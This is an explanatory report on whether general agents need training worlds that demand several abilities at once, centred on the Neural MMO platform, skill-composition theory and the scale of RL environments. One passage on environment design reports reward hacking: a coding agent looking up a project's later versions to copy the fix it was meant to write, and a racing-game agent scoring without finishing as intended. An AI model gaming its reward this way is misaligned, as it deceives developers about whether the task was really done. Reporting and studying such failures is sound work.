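# Whether general-purpose agents need training worlds that demand several abilities at once

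## What the claim is and the terms it uses

Researchers who want AI systems to act, rather than label pictures or write text, mostly train them in simulated worlds, and games are the most common kind. Each world exercises some abilities more than others. A maze requires navigation, for example, and a team game requires cooperation. A system that practises in enough of these worlds may become good at all of them, but that would not clearly show whether it is a generally capable agent or a set of separate routines stored in one network.

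Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* that agents need training tasks that demand several abilities at once. Their paper introduced Neural MMO, a simulated world modelled on massively multiplayer online games, and they make the argument in one paragraph of the introduction to explain why they thought such a world was necessary. The paragraph uses terms from two fields.

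### Agents, policies and foundation models

An agent makes decisions, and its environment is everything outside it that it interacts with. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses the example of a rabbit on a grid of four squares. At each step, the rabbit observes the state of the environment (which square it is on) and picks an action, such as moving north. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Reaching a carrot gives +10, and stepping on a hazardous square gives −100. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment usually resets.

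The agent's policy is the learned function it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. In current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Later rewards usually count for less, so the quantity to maximise is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of reward. An expert, often a person at a keyboard, performs the task, and training moves the policy towards the action the expert took in each recorded state. Both methods correct the policy only in situations that the agent encountered or the expert recorded. In other situations, the policy's behaviour depends on how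 the network generalises, which is the issue behind much of the dispute about combining skills.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They defined it as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks, and gave the language model GPT-3 as an example. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete on its own and serves as the common basis for many specialised ones. Suarez and colleagues borrowed the idea when they wrote of "foundation policies", but did not formally define the term. It most naturally means a single policy trained broadly enough to serve many tasks.

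### The argument of 2021

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Most training environments test one ability or a few, such as navigation, robustness or collaboration.
2. The real world calls on the full range of human intelligence, and no existing environment does.
3. Even if one agent could learn to solve a diverse set of environments, each requiring a different mode of reasoning, there is "no guarantee it would learn to combine them".
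4. Therefore broadly capable foundation policies need tasks that demand several modes of reasoning at once. Such tasks would do for action what large text corpora and image databases did for language and vision.

In this report, a faculty is an ability as broad as navigation or collaboration. A single-skill environment is built to exercise one faculty, or very few. In a multi-faculty world, an agent needs several faculties within one episode to do well.

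The authors' examples of narrow environments are less narrow than their argument implies. For navigation they cited DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D platform built on the engine of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Many of its levels are mazes, but Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016), in *DeepMind Lab*, also describe levels for gathering fruit and for laser tag. The laser-tag levels require aiming, guessing where opponents will go and holding key parts of the map. They presented the platform as combining vision, dexterity, navigation, planning and strategy.

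The example for robustness was Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games in which an algorithm generates the levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) examined whether agents learn a skill or memorise particular levels by training them on a limited set of levels and testing them on the full range. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the gap between training and test scores closed. The games really are narrow, and deliberately so. Success depends mainly on spotting the important objects and making the right small movements, and the designers kept demands on memory low to isolate the difficulties they wanted to study. That is a sensible reason for building narrow environments, and multi-faculty worlds give up some of the benefit, because when an agent fails in a world that calls on five faculties, it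 is much harder to tell which one caused the failure.

Suarez and colleagues' example of collaboration was a hide-and-seek game from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). "Collaboration" is a fair label because reward goes to the team, but the agents must also find their way around randomly placed walls. Over training, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and the seekers learned to get in with ramps, so an agent that could cooperate but couldn't handle a box would lose.

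So the premise about narrow environments holds in a weaker form. Each of these environments exercises some faculties much more than others, and none exercises close to the full range. How multi-faculty an environment is depends on what a single episode requires, since a platform with mazes in one level and laser tag in another can cover many faculties without requiring all of them together.

The bigger difficulty is the step from the premises to the conclusion. "No guarantee" leaves open that an agent trained on separate tasks might learn to combine them anyway, perhaps often. To conclude that foundation policies *need* multi-faculty tasks, one has to assume that agents rarely learn to combine skills without such tasks, and that there is no easier way to get the same result (such as a separate planning program that calls on individually trained skills). One also has to assume that practice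 in a multi-faculty world teaches an agent to combine skills in general, not just in the particular combinations it practised. Suarez and colleagues defend none of these assumptions in the passage, though experiments could test all of them.

The concern first arose with game environments, but *CompoWorld* (AllSpark Team, 2026) raises nearly the same one about training tasks for agents built on language models. It argues that automatic methods mostly generate tasks inside a single environment, while real work links several. In its example, an agent must look up overdue tickets in a database, find the required response in a PDF manual, and then email the managers and customers concerned.

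### What "multimodal" meant

Suarez and colleagues wrote that foundation policies need "multimodal, cognitively realistic tasks", and they used "multimodal" to refer to modes of reasoning. They designed each of Neural MMO's game systems to engage "a specific modality of intelligence", and they expected the best play to require reasoning about several systems at once. Readers today will probably take "multimodal" to mean images and text, which is close to how Bommasani and colleagues used it in the same year, for models trained on both language and vision data.

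Something can be multimodal in one sense but not the other. Agents in Neural MMO receive no images or text, only lists of nearby objects with properties such as position, health and food, yet their world is multimodal in the 2021 sense. Conversely, a model that accepts photographs and written instructions may use them only to navigate. The rest of this report uses "multimodal" in the 2021 sense and calls inputs of the other kind "images and text".

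### Three claims that "general" can cover

Someone who calls an agent general may mean any of three things. The first is side-by-side competence, where a single policy performs several separate tasks well. The second is transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another. (If it harms performance, the term is interference.) The third is skill composition, which matters most for the 2021 argument. It means using two or more skills together in one task, so that the result of one skill affects how the agent uses another.

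Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence of another. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of game-playing systems, distinguishes strong play within one game from transfer to another. It adds that a policy sharing one set of weights across many games must still pass a further test before it can be credited with transfer to an unseen game. Even transfer may amount to less than it seems. The survey describes a study of 120 training configurations in which familiarity with the controls carried over to other games more widely than knowledge of any particular game world did.

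An agent can learn two abilities without being able to combine them. Suppose an agent trains in two worlds. In the pond world, it gets thirsty, there are several pools, and it is alone. It learns to walk to the nearest pool. In the arena world, it never gets thirsty but meets opponents, and it earns +1 for winning a fight, −1 for losing and 0 for running away. It learns to attack any opponent it would probably beat. A single network learns both behaviours and gets the best possible score in each world.

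Suppose the agent is in a world with both thirst and opponents. An opponent is standing at the nearest pool, and the agent would win a fight six times in ten and die otherwise. Another pool, unguarded, is 30 steps away. If the agent has enough water left for 40 steps, it should walk, because walking is safe. If it has enough for only 20, it should fight, because it would certainly die on the walk. The right action depends on how much water is left, even though the opponent and the agent's fighting skill are the same in both cases.

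Training never required that comparison, because the agent never met an opponent while thirsty. A policy that weighs thirst against danger scores perfectly in both training worlds. So does a policy that heads for the nearest pool and attacks any opponent it would probably beat, which needlessly loses four lives in ten when water is plentiful. A policy that ignores opponents whenever it is thirsty also scores perfectly. These policies differ only in situations that training never produced, so which one the agent learns depends on how its network generalises. It may happen to learn the first, so "no guarantee" is the right strength for the premise.

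Transfer between abilities doesn't show that an agent can combine them either. Perhaps the agent learned to fight in half the usual time because it had already learned to steer at the pond. That would be a real gain, but it wouldn't show what the agent does at the guarded pool. Baker and colleagues ran an early test of transfer by giving their hide-and-seek agents separate tasks, such as navigation and construction. On a number of these tasks, the agents learned faster or ended with higher scores than agents starting from scratch, but the differences were not drastic. They took this as a sign that the learned skills were entangled and hard to adapt.

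Agents in Neural MMO face a choice much like the one at the pool, between foraging safely and fighting for what others have. The gap also appears outside invented cases. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a language model which had improved on separately trained abilities still scored 18 to 24% below its best teacher models on tasks that needed those abilities together.

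### The question for every case

Interpreting any experiment that bears on the 2021 argument requires knowing what the agent trained on together, what the experimenters held out, and what they measured.

If the agent in the example had trained in a world with both thirst and opponents, good play at the guarded pool would show skill composition, but only of a combination it had already met. Testing whether it can combine skills in a new way requires a held-out combination, meaning a test task whose component skills the agent has all trained, but never together. It helps if each component is an atomic skill, one that experimenters treat as a unit and can train or test alone. Researchers call success on such tests compositional generalisation, and *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Lake and Baroni. Held-out combinations are a fairly mild test of generalisation.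 *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ranks new combinations of familiar values as probably easier than values the agent has never seen, for which there is little reason to expect standard methods to work at all.

Studies differ in what they count as held out. Luo and colleagues point out that a new map usually keeps a game's controls and rules, while a new mode of the same game can change the rewards or the opponents. Holding out a whole game is a larger change, though an agent may succeed with navigation skills that carry over from other games, without reasoning about unfamiliar rules. Language models add a problem that Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. The experimenters know what they left out of the last stage of training, but not what was in the much larger body of text used to train the model earlier.

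A robotics pilot in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) shows how much these details can matter. The task was to place a bookmark and then a pen on an open book. Two trained robot policies each failed all ten attempts, while a general-purpose agent succeeded in all ten without a demonstration of the task. This result can't be attributed to combining alone, because one of the two components was also new to the trained policies, which made the test harder than a held-out combination. Their training data included putting a bookmark on a book and putting a pen in a holder or on a ruler, but never putting a pen on a book.

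Neither policy ever completed the combined task, but they averaged 0.40 and 0.35 because the scoring gave half marks for completing the first placement in the right order. Someone reading only the averages might conclude that the policies could sometimes do it.

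## The comparison with the text corpora behind language models

Suarez and colleagues compared the tasks they wanted with large text corpora, but did not specify which of a corpus's several properties those tasks should copy.

Text from the web is broad, because people write about almost everything. It also comes in one format. A document on contract law and a football report are both sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), so one network can learn from both with one training objective, predicting the next token. Nobody has to mark the answers, since the document itself contains the next token. The text also costs little, because people have already written it for their own reasons. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, put at tens of thousands of years of human writing.

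The property of text corpora closest to the 2021 argument is that understanding a single document usually requires several skills. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave a famous example in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader needs some grammar, an understanding of "because", and a rough idea of what councils and demonstrations are like, and each of these is little use here without the others.

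### Arora and Goyal's theory

Ten skills make 45 pairs, 120 triples and 252 groups of five, and a patient developer could perhaps build a training task for each. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, which is too many to build a task for each. An agent that can combine skills in general must therefore handle combinations it never practised.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to explain how language models could do this. They assume that language involves a large set of skills, and that an unknown process writes each passage by picking k of them at random. A reader needs all k skills to understand the passage. Multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", test whether the model understands it. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on passages that use that skill, and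 its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on passages that use both.

Arora and Goyal next connect competence to training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a text can often continue in more than one way. They assume that the rest, the excess loss, closely tracks the model's mistakes on the questions. They also assume the scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. Under the law they use, making the model and the dataset each ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss.

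Suppose a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of passages. In principle the mistakes could all land on the same skills and leave the model hopeless at them. But each passage draws on k random skills, so it is hard to find a set of bad passages that hits many skills much harder than the rest. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a fraction 1 − α of skills go wrong in at most βθ of their passages, whenever β > 1, αβ < 1 and

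H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ ‖ α).

Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), and D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The left side reflects the number of ways to choose the set of bad passages, and the right side reflects how unlikely randomly assigned skills are to concentrate in any one such set.

When θ = 0.1, the model fails on one passage in ten. With k = 8, the condition guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on no more than about 31% of the passages that use them. With k = 16 that bound drops to about 24%, and with k = 2 there is no guarantee for 80% of skills. So for the same loss, passages that mix more skills give a stronger guarantee.

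Arora and Goyal get from single skills to pairs by joining the passages two at a time. A joined passage counts as wrong if either half is wrong, so mistakes become about twice as common. Each joined passage draws on 2k random skills, which they regroup as k random pairs. If a model ten times larger has half the excess loss, this offsets the doubling of mistakes, and the guarantee that held for single skills in the smaller model holds for pairs in the larger one. Another tenfold increase in scale extends it to groups of four, and another to groups of eight.

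In their illustration, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at them one at a time. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be about as good at using most groups of eight skills together. There are more than 10²⁷ such groups. Even if every token were a separate passage with a new group of eight, training would have covered fewer than one group in 200 trillion, so the model would never have seen nearly all of the groups it was good at.

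The theory gives limited support to the case for multi-faculty worlds. It doesn't define what combining skills consists of, and Arora and Goyal note that its guarantees cover only passages from the same distribution as the training text, and that even there a model may fail to learn many combinations. The assumption that matters most for agents is that skills are mixed at random. Most groups of eight skills are absent from the training text only by chance, and the skills in them did appear together in other groupings.

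Separate training worlds don't mix skills the way text does. In the earlier example of the pond and the arena, thirst and opponents never occur together because the worlds were designed that way. If each world exercises one skill, then k = 1, and there is no episode in which to measure a pair of skills. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an agent trained this way to combine its skills, though it doesn't show that the agent can't. A later model in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) also assumes that compositional abilities depend on mixing, and that they appear after a language model has trained on enough texts in which pairs of skills occur together.

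Arora and Goyal also predict that complex text, such as a college textbook, should teach skills more effectively than simple text if loss falls equally fast on both. They knew of no study that had tested this. The equivalent prediction for agents is that complex worlds like Neural MMO should teach skills more effectively than simple ones if agents improve equally fast in both. That condition may well not hold, since an agent may find a complicated world much harder to learn.

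### Breadth or combination

A text corpus is both broad and mixed, so the comparison can support two different projects. One is to collect a very large number of environments, each of which may be narrow. The other is to build worlds that mix abilities within an episode, as Suarez and colleagues wanted. Much of the later effort has gone into the first project.

OpenAI had tried offering agents a broad range of environments in December 2016 with a platform called Universe. According to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), it would include more than a thousand games as well as desktop programs such as web browsers. The agent saw the pixels on a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, so the tasks shared a single format, much as text corpora do. Dice Insights' *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI* (2016) quoted the aim as "a single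 AI agent that can flexibly apply its past experience" to master unfamiliar environments. Clark (2016), who announced the launch as a member of the OpenAI team in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI*, hoped that Universe would speed up research as great datasets had.

SourcePulse's *universe*, a directory entry for the code, lists the platform as deprecated. The likely reasons have to be inferred from the design. The programs ran in real time, and the agent had no access to their internal code, so there was no easy way to speed up practice. An agent starting from random weights also had to learn by trial and error what the things on a screen were and what a mouse did to them before it could learn anything about the task. Neural MMO avoids both problems because it has no pictures to draw or interpret. One graphics card with 32 processor cores can run more than 19 years of real-time play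 in a few days.

In a June 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues argued for breadth again, this time for agents that start as language models. Their company, Mechanize, sells reinforcement learning environments, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They point out that before GPT-3, developers trained a general model and then adjusted it for each narrow task, whereas GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples. They think reinforcement learning is still at the pre-GPT-3 stage and that training across thousands of diverse environments will move it past that stage.

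Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Using a thousand times as many, which would be comparable to what leading developers use for pretraining, would require about 6,000 years of tasks at the same ratio, and Barnett and colleagues settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. This figure estimates how many tasks a developer would need to use that much computation in R1's proportions. It does not estimate how much variety an agent needs before it generalises.

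To supply tasks on that scale, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which an agent receives a detailed specification and a working program and has to write software that behaves identically. Existing software is plentiful, as text is, and a grader can compare the two programs' behaviour. Copying an encryption tool with 10,000 lines of code would also require the agent to read closely, write code, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working for a long time, all within one episode. But the tasks are all programming, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that the resulting systems would be competent at management or at planning outside software. They also concede that good tests are hard to write.

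The forum post *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* disputes that there will be a sudden jump. AI companies were already acquiring better environments in 2024 and 2025, so its author expects further improvements to only continue the existing trend. That seems a fair objection to the phrase "GPT-3 moment", but breadth could still be very useful.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a text corpus, an agent's training data change with its behaviour, which complicates both projects, especially the second. A multi-faculty world makes combinations of demands available, but whether they appear in the training data depends on the agent's policy. For example, an agent in a world with thirst and opponents may learn early on to run from everyone it meets. It will then rarely stand near a guarded pool when low on water, even though the world contains many such pools.

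A language model can also learn from a passage that is far too hard for it, because there is still a next token to predict, but an agent trained by the usual methods learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt. Those methods work by comparing better attempts with worse ones. The set of usable tasks therefore changes with the agent's ability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes filtering synthesised tasks for this reason, keeping only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

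Someone also has to design the reward. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments, and the most common worry was reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might look through later versions of a project to find the fix it was supposed to write. Universe had this kind of problem in 2016. *Incident 65* in a database of AI incidents records that an agent playing the racing game *CoastRunners* did not complete it in the way its developers intended. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports problems with nearly all of the open-source environments its developers tried, including reward hacking and incomplete task descriptions. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek had several agents attempt each new task and another agent inspect their attempts for loopholes.

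The last difference is that worlds have to be built. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as the messaging program Slack. Running the tasks is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task at 500,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. With five reuses, the computing for each task costs $2,400. Mechanize, which sells expensive, carefully made tasks, uses this to argue for them.

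Automation is closing part of this gap. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments in code, each backed by a database, for areas such as shopping and travel. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, put the cost of that method at about $4 per environment. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the corpora themselves, turning text from Wikipedia or the web archive CommonCrawl into interactive environments. Automatically generated environments still need reliable graders, though, and they consist mostly of databases and tools, unlike the persistent, populated world that Suarez and colleagues had in mind.

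### How many environments developers use

Counts of training environments are hard to compare because people use the word "environment" differently. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules that fix which actions are available, how the world changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Under this definition, a new goal with the same rules is a new task, not a new environment. Many developers use the word more loosely, and Barber and Denain found that some people call a software container with a single task an environment.

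DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on about 85,000 agent tasks. Of these, 50,275 involved web search, 24,667 involved software repair, and 5,908 involved solving problems by running code. The other 4,417 came from 1,827 synthesised environments and included tasks such as planning a three-day trip in which the hotel price limits the restaurant budget. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) reports more than 100,000 "agent scaffolds and environments" for its M2.5 model, a figure that counts both the worlds and the software that connects the model to them. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks, all in software engineering. Avalon-M1 had 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks, but trained on only 30,509 of those tasks. Little is publicly known about the market that supplies the leading American developers, although *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had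 discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

So developers have reached the "thousands of environments" of the Mechanize essay, at least on a generous definition. The most careful test of whether this variety helps, by He and colleagues, used language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They varied the number of worlds (distinct code repositories, apps or websites), the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task, and measured success on held-out tests. Their fitted curves imply that doubling the number of worlds removes about 26% of the reducible loss, while doubling the number of attempts removes about 7%. In one comparison on software tasks, spreading 64 environment instances over eight repositories instead of one raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. When there were few environments,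 adding tasks hardly helped.

Other results give weaker support for the same conclusion. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems in four kinds of coding environment did better on maths tests than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports that increasing the number of environments from 100 to 422 raised the score on a tool-use benchmark only modestly, from 35.0% to 37.5%.

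These all measure transfer, not skill composition. Work on the combination reading is more recent. Like CompoWorld, *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks that span several environments. Its developers recorded how real tools feed into one another, drew these links as a graph, and generated tasks by walking along it. They made the tasks harder by lengthening the walk or crossing more environments. CoreCraft instead combines skills within one world, a simulated company.

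### What an agent inherits from a language model

Suarez and colleagues' agents began with random weights, so they had to learn everything from the training world. An agent built on a language model has already trained on descriptions of wells, ambushes and rationing. If Arora and Goyal are right, it may also have acquired many combinations of skills that its training text never contained. Perhaps nobody needs to build a training world equivalent to the text corpus, because such an agent has already learned from the corpus itself and only needs some practice in acting on what it learned.

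Luo (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, analysed more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments and found that the field had split between work that relies on the prior knowledge in language models and work that pursues generalisation within particular domains.

DeepSeek's experiments suggest that agents inherit some general ability from language training, but not all they need. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not improve V3.2's performance on three benchmarks of tool use, one of which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Training only on the synthesised general tasks improved all three substantially, even though it did not include the benchmarks' own tools and environments. The model trained on code and search came from a separate run, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, both models had broad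 language training, and that was not enough for practice in code and search to carry over to other kinds of work. The models in He and colleagues' study had also started from large text corpora, and they still gained more from new worlds than from anything else.

None of this settles whether combinations of abilities carry over from text to action. A language model can probably explain that a traveller with plenty of water should walk on to the unguarded pool. To act on this, the model would have to track its own water over hundreds of steps and notice when the balance of risks had changed, two things people seldom write down. Experiments that teach language models single skills and then test them on combinations get closer to an answer.

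## Neural MMO, a world built to require several faculties at once

Neural MMO is a good place to see what agents learn in a world that requires several faculties, because its agents start from nothing. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural MMO*, Suarez (2024) traces the project to the summer of 2017, when he was an undergraduate. He had noticed that even mundane human tasks depend on interconnected long-term goals, and he concluded that an agent could not learn such reasoning from scratch "inside of an environment that does not require it". His example was theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Atari games don't require it, so work on Atari can't show whether current methods can learn it. Massively multiplayer online games looked more promising to him because thousands of players share one lasting world with its own economy, and developers had already run such worlds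 on 1990s hardware.

### Food, water and fighting

The 2021 version is a grid of tiles. Agents can walk on grass and forest but not on stone or water, and lava kills them. A small map is 128 by 128 tiles and holds up to 256 agents for 1,024 steps. A large map is 1,024 by 1,024 tiles and holds up to 1,024 agents for 8,192 steps. At 0.6 seconds of game time per step, an episode lasts about ten minutes on a small map and a little over 80 on a large one. An algorithm generates the maps, so researchers can train agents on as many as they like. Each agent sees seven tiles in every direction, and at each step it can move one tile and attack someone.

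Suarez and colleagues built four game systems on top of this grid, each aimed at particular faculties. The resource system was designed to exercise navigation and the weighing of several goals at once. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which an agent starts with ten units each of food, water and health, and loses one unit of food and one of water at every step. Its health starts to fall when either runs out and recovers when both are above half. The agent gets food by stepping onto a forest tile, which is then bare until it regrows, and drinks by standing next to water. Water never runs out, but there are only a few pools, and a hundred other agents may want to use them.

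Agents compete directly through combat. They attack in one of three styles, melee, range or mage, and can take resources from their targets. In the 2020 version, a successful mage attack also briefly freezes the target, which can give a weaker agent time to escape. Good fighters can keep others out of a resource-rich area, while agents that are better at manoeuvring can survive by foraging and dodging attackers. The guarded pool described earlier can therefore arise in ordinary play.

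Suarez and colleagues designed the third system, skill progression, to require long-term planning. Skills improve with use, so an agent that forages a lot gets more from each tile and can carry more, and one that fights a lot hits harder and survives more damage. The last system adds scripted characters that wander the map and carry armour. Passive ones are weak and run away, neutral ones fight back, and hostile ones hunt the agents. An agent that kills one gets its armour, so it has to decide which fights are worth the danger. Agents face this choice whatever the other learning agents do.

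Researchers can switch each system on or off, so a world with the same tiles and controls can require one skill or several. This makes it somewhat easier to trace failures to a cause, which is hard in a complicated world.

### Professions, trade and assigned tasks

Suarez expanded the world in 2022 with version 1.6, which added a market and eight professions. Three of the professions are the combat styles. Of the other five, fishing and herbalism produce supplies that restore food, water or health, while prospecting, carving and alchemy each produce ammunition for one combat style. The professions depend on one another. A herbalist needs increasingly good gloves to make better poultices, and scripted characters drop gloves, among other things, when a fighter defeats them. The fighter uses up ammunition, which a gatherer has to make. Agents sell their surplus on the market for gold and buy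 what they lack.

When Suarez tested this economy with scripted agents, those that stuck to one profession gained experience faster and got better tools and equipment than those that divided their time among several. He intended this, because he wanted a world that rewards division of labour. But it complicates the case for multi-faculty worlds. The richer an economy becomes, the more an agent can leave to others, and an agent in a world with eight professions may need to practise only one. Even the specialists used a broad set of faculties, though, since they still had to forage, find their way, stay alive and trade.

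*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) kept these mechanics and let each agent have its own task. A task uses a predicate, a short piece of code that checks the game state and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how nearly the agent has met some condition, so an agent can earn partial reward for partial progress. In one example, a given number of teammates must each have a hat, top, bottom, weapon and ammunition of a certain level. If the task also specifies which teammates need melee, ranged or magical gear, the team has to use all eight professions. The researchers had planned to include team tasks in the next competition, but postponed them because the available learning software could not easily handle them.

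### What agents learned from a reward for survival

In the 2021 experiments, Suarez and colleagues used a small network with a single recurrent layer of 64 units, which lets an agent carry some memory from one step to the next. All the agents shared the network's weights but acted separately. In the main experiment the reward was −1 for dying and 0 otherwise.

On small maps with every system switched on, agents first learned to forage and explore. Then they learned to fight, and their average lifetime fell because each agent now lived among competent attackers. Finally, they learned to pick out the passive scripted characters, which give combat experience and armour at little risk. The reward had no term for food, fighting or armour. Suarez and colleagues attribute the sequence to an "autocurriculum", in which competitors set one another steadily harder problems, as the hiders and seekers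 did in Baker and colleagues' work.

This is probably the best evidence Neural MMO has produced for the 2021 argument. Killing a weak character now to survive an attack later uses one ability for the sake of another, and nobody had to design a lesson to teach it. But the agents learned this combination by practising it, and the experiment did not test them on a combination they hadn't practised. The last stage was also limited. In the published results for small maps, trained fighters averaged 0.27 on the measure of armour level, so most of them can't have had much armour, if any.

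The number of other agents on a map affected what each agent had to learn. With combat switched off, Suarez and colleagues trained agents for a day in populations of up to 4, 32 or 256. Average lifetime rose with population, from 89 steps to 144 and then 227, and agents travelled further from their starting points (7.7, 11.4 and 15.4 tiles on average). An agent in a small population can live on the food that grows nearby, but in a large population its neighbours eat that food first, so it has to learn to look elsewhere. The agents trained for the same length of time but may not have gained equal experience. However, in an earlier test in Suarez's thesis, agents from larger training populations always did better than those from smaller ones when he put them in the same world.

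The number of training maps mattered less than the Procgen results would suggest. Agents trained on one map lived 66 steps on it and 53 on unfamiliar maps. With 32 training maps the gap almost disappeared (61.9 steps against 61.6), and 256 maps gave much the same result. Agents start all around the edge of a map and cannot see far, so each map supplies about 32 quite different starting positions, which may be why so few maps were enough.

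Agents trained on 16,384 maps lived only 52 steps in training, but they killed scripted characters for equipment three times as often as agents trained on 32 maps. Perhaps the extra variety helped them progress further from foraging to fighting. But the runs differed in length, so this is at most weak evidence.

Simple scripted programs still beat the learned policies. The scripted forager searches for the best route to food and water. The scripted fighter crudely combines foraging with fighting. It runs the same search, but also attacks neighbours that look weaker and flees from stronger ones. In the results below, lifetime is measured in steps, and achievement is a score for milestones such as obtaining armour or crossing the map.

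| Policy | Lifetime, small maps | Achievement, small maps | Lifetime, large maps | Achievement, large maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned forager | 132 | 2.08 | 356 | 2.75 |
| Scripted forager | 252 | 7.56 | 3,224 | 28.97 |
| Learned fighter | 52 | 3.35 | 57 | 2.34 |
| Scripted fighter | 77 | 3.45 | 426 | 10.75 |

Each policy played against copies of itself, which makes the rows hard to compare. The scripted fighter can do everything the scripted forager can, yet it dies much sooner because its neighbours are fighters too. This effect is too small to account for the gap between learned and scripted policies on large maps. Training on those maps was unstable, and policies got worse if it went on too long. Suarez and colleagues found that agents trained on small maps survived longer on large maps than agents trained there (73 steps against 57), so the gap was at least partly due to training.

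The agents did worst at teamwork. Suarez and colleagues put 128 agents into teams of four with a shared reward. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented teammates from attacking each other and added a reward for attacking other agents. The teams then learned to split into pairs and fight other pairs, which Suarez and colleagues did not find very sophisticated.

### The competitions of 2022

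Outside entrants soon did much better. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at the 2022 IJCAI conference, which used a version of the game without the professions and market. Sixteen teams of eight agents shared each map and scored points for exploring, foraging, acquiring equipment and defeating opponents. The hardest targets were to travel 127 tiles, reach skill level 50 in foraging, obtain level 20 equipment and defeat six players. The organisers received 1,679 submissions, and the best policies fully completed the task. Scripted entries led at first, but learned ones overtook them, and did so sooner in rounds with stronger opponents.

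That result weakens any conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot cope with such a world, but it is less informative about combining faculties. Only one member of a team had to reach each target, so a team could get full marks with one good explorer, one good fighter and so on. A single network was allowed to control all eight agents, and it may have had all four abilities. Four entries reached nearly identical totals in different ways. One relied on killing other players and was short of equipment, while another did well at foraging and equipment.

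A second contest that year, at the NeurIPS conference, used the version with professions and a market. Suárez and colleagues report that even the top entries did not learn to use all the game's systems, and that agents within a team specialised only to a limited extent. They think the likely cause was the objective, survival, which is so broad that a few dominant strategies satisfy it. An agent with one of those strategies can ignore the rest of the game. They built the task system partly in response, since an agent whose task is to make money in the market has to use the market.

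### The competition of 2023

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which each agent received a task at the start of an episode, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating others. A language model had turned the code for each task into a list of numbers, which the policy took as input alongside its view of the game. The organisers' baseline policy was small, with 3.9 million parameters.

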